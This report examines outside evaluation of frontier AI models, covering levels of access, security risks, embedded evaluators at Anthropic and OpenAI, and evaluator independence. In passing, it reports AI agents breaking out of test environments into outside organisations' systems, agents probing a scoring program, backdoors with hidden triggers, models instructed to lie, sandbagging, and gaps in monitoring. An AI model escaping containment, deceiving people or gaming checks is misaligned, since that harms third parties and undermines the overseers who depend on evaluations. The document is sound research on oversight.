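How much an evaluator can learn depends on what the developer lets it see and do. One who can only send questions to the finished model learns less than one who can also turn off its safeguards, read its internal activity and ask the staff how they trained it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have.

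### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send text to the model and read the reply. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal information. With white-box access, the evaluator can see the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the activations, which are the numbers the model calculates as it processes a text.

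Log-probabilities are typical grey-box information. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, but a black-box tester sees only the token the model picks. Suppose a model agrees to write malware once in 1,000 tries. A black-box tester would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it agree. A tester who sees the probabilities could estimate the rate from a few queries, at least if a single word separates agreement from refusal.

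Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what belongs in each group. Black-box access can include much more than the public gets, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, versions from earlier in training and the model's full reasoning text. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, although it lets the evaluator change the model rather than see more of it.

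As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had reportedly tried white-box access on a closed model. Access widened in other ways during the year. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information about how the companies use those models.

### Questions that depend on access

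Suppose again that a developer reports 14 captured flags out of 100. To learn whether the model could capture more if someone got past its safeguards, an evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. The evaluator must also be able to turn off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. To test whether the safeguards work, the evaluator needs the version that customers will use.

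Evaluators need access to the model's original reasoning text, which developers sometimes hide or replace with a summary. The text helps explain why the model failed a task. If the model wrote that it would rather not attack a computer, for example, its failure to do so is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

Evaluators most need fine-tuning access when the developer sells a fine-tuning service, because they have to fine-tune the model themselves to find out whether a customer could train the safeguards away.

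Some questions are almost impossible to answer with black-box access, which lets evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. One is whether the model has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as a secret phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token phrases, and a black-box tester would have to find the right one. White-box methods, which examine the model's internals, can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties.

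An evaluator needs to search the training data to find out whether the model has already seen the 100 exercises. A canary string in the test files helps only if the evaluator can search for it in that data. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run controlled searches so that the developer does not have to hand over the dataset.

Evaluators can use internal safety documents to see whether the developer's own staff got a score higher than 14. At a minimum, a developer can offer an assurance, as OpenAI once did when it gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could check such a statement and look for mistakes in the method.

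A company's documents describe how it is supposed to decide whether to release a model, but evaluators may have to interview staff to learn how it really decides. For example, an engineer might know that a manager overruled the testing team. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see records of computing use, which can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned.

Time, queries and computing power determine how far an evaluator can pursue any of these questions. The sample contract clause calls for 500 runs, or 500 million tokens if each run used a million. At a cap of one million tokens an hour, the runs would take almost three weeks, and the evaluator would have no time to test whether better tools raise the score.

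Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones, adapt their tools or repeat failed runs. But a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model before release.

### Access Levels and the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level for each of these standards.

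| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including a version without refusals, the reasoning text and an off switch for the classifiers | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Adds all activations, more flexible fine-tuning and direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | Outline of training topics, the developer's standing instructions to the model, details of safeguards, assurances about internal tests | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports and transcripts |
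| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues inferred these levels from the Code's provisions and from what developers have done; the Code does not contain them. For example, the Code requires signatories to give outsiders who monitor a released model the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning text. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the risks and costs are similar. The 20 working days come from an appendix to the Code, which treats that period as appropriate for most risks and methods.

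The paper acknowledges that the Code is open to other interpretations. Its minimum also depends on the industry, because the Code defines best practice by what developers generally accept. The minimum will rise if developers become more open and stay low if they all hold back.

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes parts of it, including several versions of their safeguards, details of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses.

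Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how certain an auditor needs to be. Higher levels require deeper access, among other things. At the first level, an auditor with black-box access for a few weeks can find obvious dangers but has to take the company's word for most things. At the second, an auditor with grey-box access, internal documents and several months could find careless work or a favourable result picked from many. At the third, white-box access to all models over several years should expose most deliberate concealment. The fourth would withstand a company actively trying to deceive its auditors, but nobody can yet provide it. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two.

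### What access, data and computing power can buy

Developers are most reluctant to share a model's internals, so it would be useful to know when an evaluator could use more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues studied this in three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network, or "probe", to act as the auditor and answer the audit's question. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it had to learn from and how large it was, using its size to represent computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

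One audit estimated a fairness gap. If a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. In symbols, it is

gap = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|,

where f(x) is the model's decision on applicant x, a marks the group and E stands for the average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers, and varied how strongly the training rewarded or penalised a gap. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the model's responses and estimated the gap from them.

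Another audit tested whether a probe could tell honest responses from falsified ones. A dishonest developer falsifies a response by receiving one query but reporting the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this audit. They chose each substitute query to be as similar as possible to the real one while getting the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

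The lie-detection experiments used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from a public collection in which a hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally judged that statement correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

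The table shows how much each resource improved the results. For falsified answers and lies, the measure is AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in error) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | 0.02–0.10 |
| Falsified answers (rise in AUROC) | About 0.19 in total | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
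| Lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.13 from the first hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

Access did little to help measure the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough answers. A falsified answer is a plausible "yes" or "no", and the auditor cannot tell from it which query produced it. To detect the substitution, the probe needs the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The layer closest to the input was especially useful, probably because it retains details of the query that later layers lose. For lies, almost all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output.

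Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off between resources such as access and data as an "exchange rate". They draw lines through all the combinations that give equally good audits. If a line connects deep access and little data with shallow access and a lot of data, an auditor can exchange one for the other. In lie detection, a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while a probe without hidden layers scored only 0.90 with 3,000, thirty times as many. For falsified answers, no amount of data could replace access, because a probe given only "yes" or "no" stayed at about 0.50.

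An evaluator could use such figures in negotiations. If it only wants to measure a fairness gap, it could drop its request for internals in return for a higher query limit. But a rate calculated for one model may be wrong for another. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

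The simulations also have limits that matter for a regulator. The classifiers were tiny and worked on invented data. Even with full access, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. Some did no better than guessing, and training on more transcripts often made the problem worse. The contour lines show the best of 64 runs, but a real auditor would not know which run was best. Drawing the lines also requires full access and the correct answers. None of the audits tested dangerous capabilities, fine-tuning or access to training data, so a regulator cannot use the results to determine how much access a hacking test needs.

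In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and others had teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and a team with only API access did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison does not show how much each helped. Deeper access does not guarantee success. In the sandbagging games run by Taylor and colleagues, tools that read the models' internal activity gave better clues than transcripts did, but also raised false alarms.

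### The developers' case for holding back

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Competitors would benefit from knowing how a company selects its training data, and evaluators who work for several developers could pass this on accidentally. Even log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Training data may include personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may prevent foreign evaluators from seeing some material.

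Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Models without safeguards can also harm bystanders during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, third-party evaluators' test environments and broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had no cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured environment let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.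 OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two of its external testing partners in August. These cases support strict rules for test environments, but not keeping tests in-house, since OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own test.

### The access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for a task force of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper includes a matrix rating how much each type of access contributes to each of several security risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a "medium" rating means the access helps but is not the main route. The table leaves out the low ratings.

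| What the evaluator can use | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Bypassing safeguards | Copying the model, misuse, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |
| Internals, read only | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Reconstructing the developer's methods, bypassing safeguards, misuse, stolen credentials |
| Internals, with power to change them | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, misuse, access that outlasts the test | Theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
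| System settings | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |
| Training data | Reconstructing the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Tampering, misuse, stolen credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstructing the developer's methods, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts the test | Bypassing safeguards |
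| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test | Theft of the model, tampering, misuse, accidental exposure |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that the power to change a model's internals carries the most. They also find that stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test make almost every other risk worse. A developer can therefore reduce much of the danger with ordinary security measures, whatever the evaluator is testing.

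The ratings are judgements based on published research, known incidents and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative". Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project. The matrix rates the total risk of each type of access, not the risk an evaluator adds. Asking a model questions gets a high risk rating for bypassing safeguards, but once a model is public, any customer can try the same thing. Changing a model's internals also gets high ratings, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer deletes after the test, cannot tamper with the version that customers use.

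### How developers can share access more safely

Remote tools let an evaluator work with a model's internals without receiving the weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the evaluator an interface for requesting activations or starting fine-tuning runs. Charnock and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the risk of theft. Secure hardware could go further by keeping each side's secrets from the other, but it has only been tested in small trials.

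For more sensitive material, evaluators can work in a secure room at the developer's offices or on a device that the developer monitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies planning a merger already use "clean rooms" to examine each other's confidential information. Different auditors can also examine different parts of a company, so that no single auditor sees everything. Some evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

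Tiered vetting reserves the riskiest access for people who need it and have passed stricter checks. A tester who only sends prompts might sign a confidentiality agreement, while someone who works with the weights would also go through personnel screening. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers access to more permissive models. They also suggest checking an evaluator's security before giving it access and setting its credentials to expire automatically.

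These safeguards can conflict with a fair test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries, which would help catch a thief. But the logs would also show the developer what the test contains. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that keep the developer from watching or influencing what happens in them. One solution might be for an independent body to hold the logs and open them only if it suspects a breach.

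A company can also use security as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate reasons. Under the example rule, an evaluator that could not get a version of the model without refusals would report that it could not confirm the 14 flags, and the regulator could then withhold permission to release the model.

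### Evaluators as targets

Developers also have to consider whether an evaluator can protect what it receives. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In one, in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets a program use a company's models) and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model developer had given METR for free.

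METR did not notice the theft sooner because its own evaluations use so many tokens and the key had no spending limit. However, the researcher had no access to sensitive data, and the key worked only for public models. METR treats keys to unreleased models, or to models without safeguards, as more sensitive and keeps them behind internal barriers. If the attacker had stolen one of those keys, the loss could have been far more serious than $600,000 of credits.

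In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models.

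An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. The hackers had briefly probed the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken any non-public data. This is METR's own account, though an outside security firm confirmed its findings about the March theft. METR changed some minor wording after showing a draft to AI companies it works with.

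METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services to a separate system and made its credentials expire sooner. A small university group might not be able to afford to do the same, so strict security requirements could shrink a field that already has too few evaluators. But a developer could cheaply issue keys that expire at the end of the test, have a spending limit and work only from the evaluator's own network. These limits are needed even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because a thief with an unrestricted key could use the model from anywhere.

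## Evaluators who work inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI, says evaluators should be able to use the same systems, read the same documents and question the same people as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. One advantage of this arrangement is that evaluators who work in the developer's offices, on its computers, do not need an access key that a thief could use from anywhere.

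Remote evaluators usually test one version of a model through an API, so they can hardly check some of the developer's claims. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring of internal AI agents missed less than 0.1% of their traffic. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. An outsider who could see which activities the monitors covered might have noticed the gap earlier. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would have to trust that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

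### Resident inspectors in other industries

In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised embedded evaluators in September. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, permanently stations staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. A slaughterhouse may not operate unless a federal inspector is present.

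Embedded bank inspectors work for a regulator, and federal law gives them their access. A bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. An embedded AI evaluator has only the rights the developer agrees to grant. METR can report that a safeguard at Anthropic is weak, but cannot order Anthropic to fix it. The European Commission's power to appoint experts and compel access is closer to the banking model, although it covers individual evaluations rather than a permanent presence.

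### The first two engagements

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had previously identified.

The second engagement followed the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August, trying to understand what the agents had done and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood Research, 2026). They had planned only two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could ask how it had assembled the data and address weaknesses in earlier drafts.

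The three investigators had six days on site to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had used. If all three worked every day, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts and 67,000 entries a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in API credits. The investigators also estimated that about 10% of the activity they were investigating was missing from the records, and that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed did not faithfully record what the agents had done.

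The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it to test an explanation. Even so, they identified a drive to understand how the scoring program worked as one of the agents' main motives, which a score alone could not have shown.

OpenAI also influenced the scope. The report gives its dates as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt (2026), in a blog post also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that OpenAI defined 7–13 July as the period of the incident. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that, for a fuller investigation, investigators should be able to search the training data to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. They could go further by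 removing parts of that data and seeing how the model's behaviour changed.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can redact some information.

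Three weeks later, METR published an assessment, based on a high level of access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Deep access does not help much if the company's own experts cannot agree on what the evidence means.

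Some of METR's writing about Anthropic does not depend on this access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after the announcement, so a reader could easily mistake it for a product of the new arrangement.

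### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company:

- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for them: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.
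- *METR* will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from during the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a METR assessment of its monitors.
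- *Transluce* will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their original reasoning text. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each embedded staff member.
- *Goodfire*, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

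Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If OpenAI controls the work, ISO/IEC would class it as a first-party activity. Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns.

### The seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an embedded assessment begins. The table gives the main options and what they recommend.

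| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All three at a minimum, and more areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Internal systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they meet agreed goals, or continuously | Continuously |
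| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If continuous work is not yet possible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them in advance; the developer must give a specific reason for refusing information |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
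| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body |

The recommendation that evaluators stay continuously depends on how quickly developers change their systems. A fixed period is easier to staff, but the evaluators may run out of time, and a deadline discourages them from pursuing an unexpected finding. The assessment also goes out of date as the company gives its agents new tools or changes its monitoring. Evaluators who stay can check whether a fix still works months later. But they may grow too close to the company, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues outside the developer periodically review their findings.

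Timing matters more when visits are occasional, because a developer that chooses the date may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits, which are standard in food inspection and nuclear safeguards, give a better picture of normal conditions, but an AI developer may need time to vet the visitors and arrange secure access. The developer could solve part of this problem by vetting a team in advance and letting the team choose when to come.

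Evaluators need several sources of information because each has weaknesses. Staff know things documents leave out, but they may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels evaluators cannot see. Direct tests of a live system can show whether a safeguard works, but they may trigger false alarms or disrupt other work.

Embedding evaluators gives developers further reasons to limit access. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their task, and a court may later order them to hand over what they wrote. A court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest the usual security measures and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, but they accept that developers will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk.

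### The Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on all frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, among them METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in good access. The letter sets five conditions:

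1. The evaluators are independent and control what they write. No frontier company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
3. The evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
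4. The company does not retaliate against them for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. They get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. The company may withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The Forum asks for several evaluators from the start, while Charnock and colleagues would involve more than one where the work demands it. But the Forum does not specify how long an assessment should last, so a six-week visit could meet all five of its conditions and still fall well short of the continuous presence that the GovAI paper recommends.

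### What the companies promised and what they have arranged

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to both sets of standards. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, and METR's team has nearly the same permissions as Anthropic staff who do comparable work. He also pledged that evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. So far, Anthropic has announced only that METR will assess risks, which may or may not include both tasks. Accenture, which Anthropic also considers an independent evaluator, would probably fail the Forum's first condition because the two companies have a joint business group.

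OpenAI more convincingly meets the condition of having multiple evaluators, but its pilots fall short on access and duration. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant such requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse.

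Contact with staff is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees may not want to report problems if the company has to be told first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

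OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The programme does not yet satisfy that pledge, though it may well satisfy the Accord, which contains little about access.

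All four OpenAI assessments concentrate on alignment, monitoring or both. None focuses mainly on the security controls and permissions meant to contain internal agents, although those controls failed in the Hugging Face incident and are one of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues consider essential.

Other companies have promised less. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments.

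### Objections and replies

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last point is hard to dispute. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement. But a developer could reduce access more quietly by refusing one request at a time. Transluce plans to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which would make this harder to hide. A law or a contract with a long notice period would offer stronger protection.

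Team size is a more practical problem. METR has six people at Anthropic and has also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. In the Hugging Face investigation, the records of a single incident quickly overwhelmed three skilled people. Evaluators can use AI agents to read more, but then they have to check the agents' work, and some of those agents will come from the developer they are assessing.

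A developer can also steer evaluators towards subjects where it expects to do well. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Some agreement on scope is unavoidable, because six people cannot examine a whole company. The GovAI paper proposes fixing a minimum set of subjects and letting evaluators pursue unexpected findings beyond it.

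Supporters reply that these are early pilots and already go deeper than any remote test. Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face incident happened too early for tests of a finished model to catch it, though that does not prove that embedded evaluators would have. METR's visit to Anthropic in March is better evidence, because one person found real faults in three weeks. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedding only a "good first step" that may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

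Outsiders also cannot repeat some embedded work, however much access the evaluators had. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An outsider can rerun 100 capture-the-flag exercises, but cannot repeat an interview with an engineer or inspect a monitoring system that has since changed. The Forum therefore wants embedded evaluations to complement public disclosure and wider access for other researchers, not replace them.

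## What makes an evaluator independent

Under the example rule, an evaluator who counts 22 flags instead of 14 has to report a result that stops a release. An independent evaluator can do that without the developer blocking the report or punishing the evaluator for it later. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation similarly. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and results, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests and keep assessing models over time.

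Independence in this sense has several parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others:

- *Money*: its income does not depend on the developer, or on people with a stake in the developer's success.
- *Staff ties*: the people doing the work have no jobs, shares, job offers or close relationships at the company.
- *Choice of questions*: the evaluator decides what to test and what counts as a failure.
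- *Tools and computers*: it can run the tests itself, and nobody can switch off the equipment halfway.
- *Freedom to publish*: it can report a bad result in its own words.
- *Future access*: a bad result will not cost it access to the next model.

An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. This pressure is easy to overlook because the developer doesn't have to make a threat.

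### Four hard cases

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers. It has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it declines gifts made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. It does accept "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Such tokens can be worth a lot of money. A thief with a stolen METR key ran up about $600,000 in usage. Free use of a model to test that same model seems harmless, since the evaluator needs it anyway and cannot pay salaries with it. Free use for general research is closer to a subsidy, because losing it would hurt work that has nothing to do with the developer. METR is therefore largely independent of developers financially, but less independent in its computing resources and future access to models.

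Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's published criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client's fees, but it builds part of its business on Claude, so a finding that delayed a model could delay Accenture's work for its own customers.

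A fee from the developer need not by itself disqualify an evaluator. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay but refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. It also takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Such rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but they do less to stop an evaluator from favouring a developer to win its next contract. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that an evaluator who needs continuous demand from the companies it tests has a reason to keep them happy.

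Thurnherr and colleagues list independence among the advantages of having government institutes develop evaluations, along with information security and access to classified material. The UK's AI Security Institute has strong financial independence and freedom to choose its questions, but it tests unreleased models by agreement, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to share its next model. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may also prefer not to quarrel with them. Voluntary schemes can restrict reporting too. When the American institute made Scale AI an outside evaluator in 2025, developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

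The best-known dispute over a developer-funded benchmark concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the set. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who was paying. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it later arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them from the company. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI's control of the test items was a bigger weakness than its funding. Under the example rule, a developer that owned the 100 exercises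 could train its model to fail them.

### AEF-1, condition by condition

Calling all four of these organisations "independent", or none of them, would hide the differences. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, instead sets separate minimum conditions and gives evaluators a checklist to complete for each evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. The conditions are these:

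1. *No control by the developer.* The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A subsidiary would fail, but a firm that merely receives a fee might pass.
2. *Disclosure of conflicts.* The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist covers shares in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer holds, and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
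3. *Technical access.* The evaluator needs at least open-ended queries, and ideally the model's internals. A developer that runs the 100 exercises itself and sends over the scores does not meet this condition.
4. *Computing power.* There must be enough for exploration and repeated tests, so a quota that covers a single run is too small.
5. *Time.* The evaluator must have long enough for a thorough assessment.
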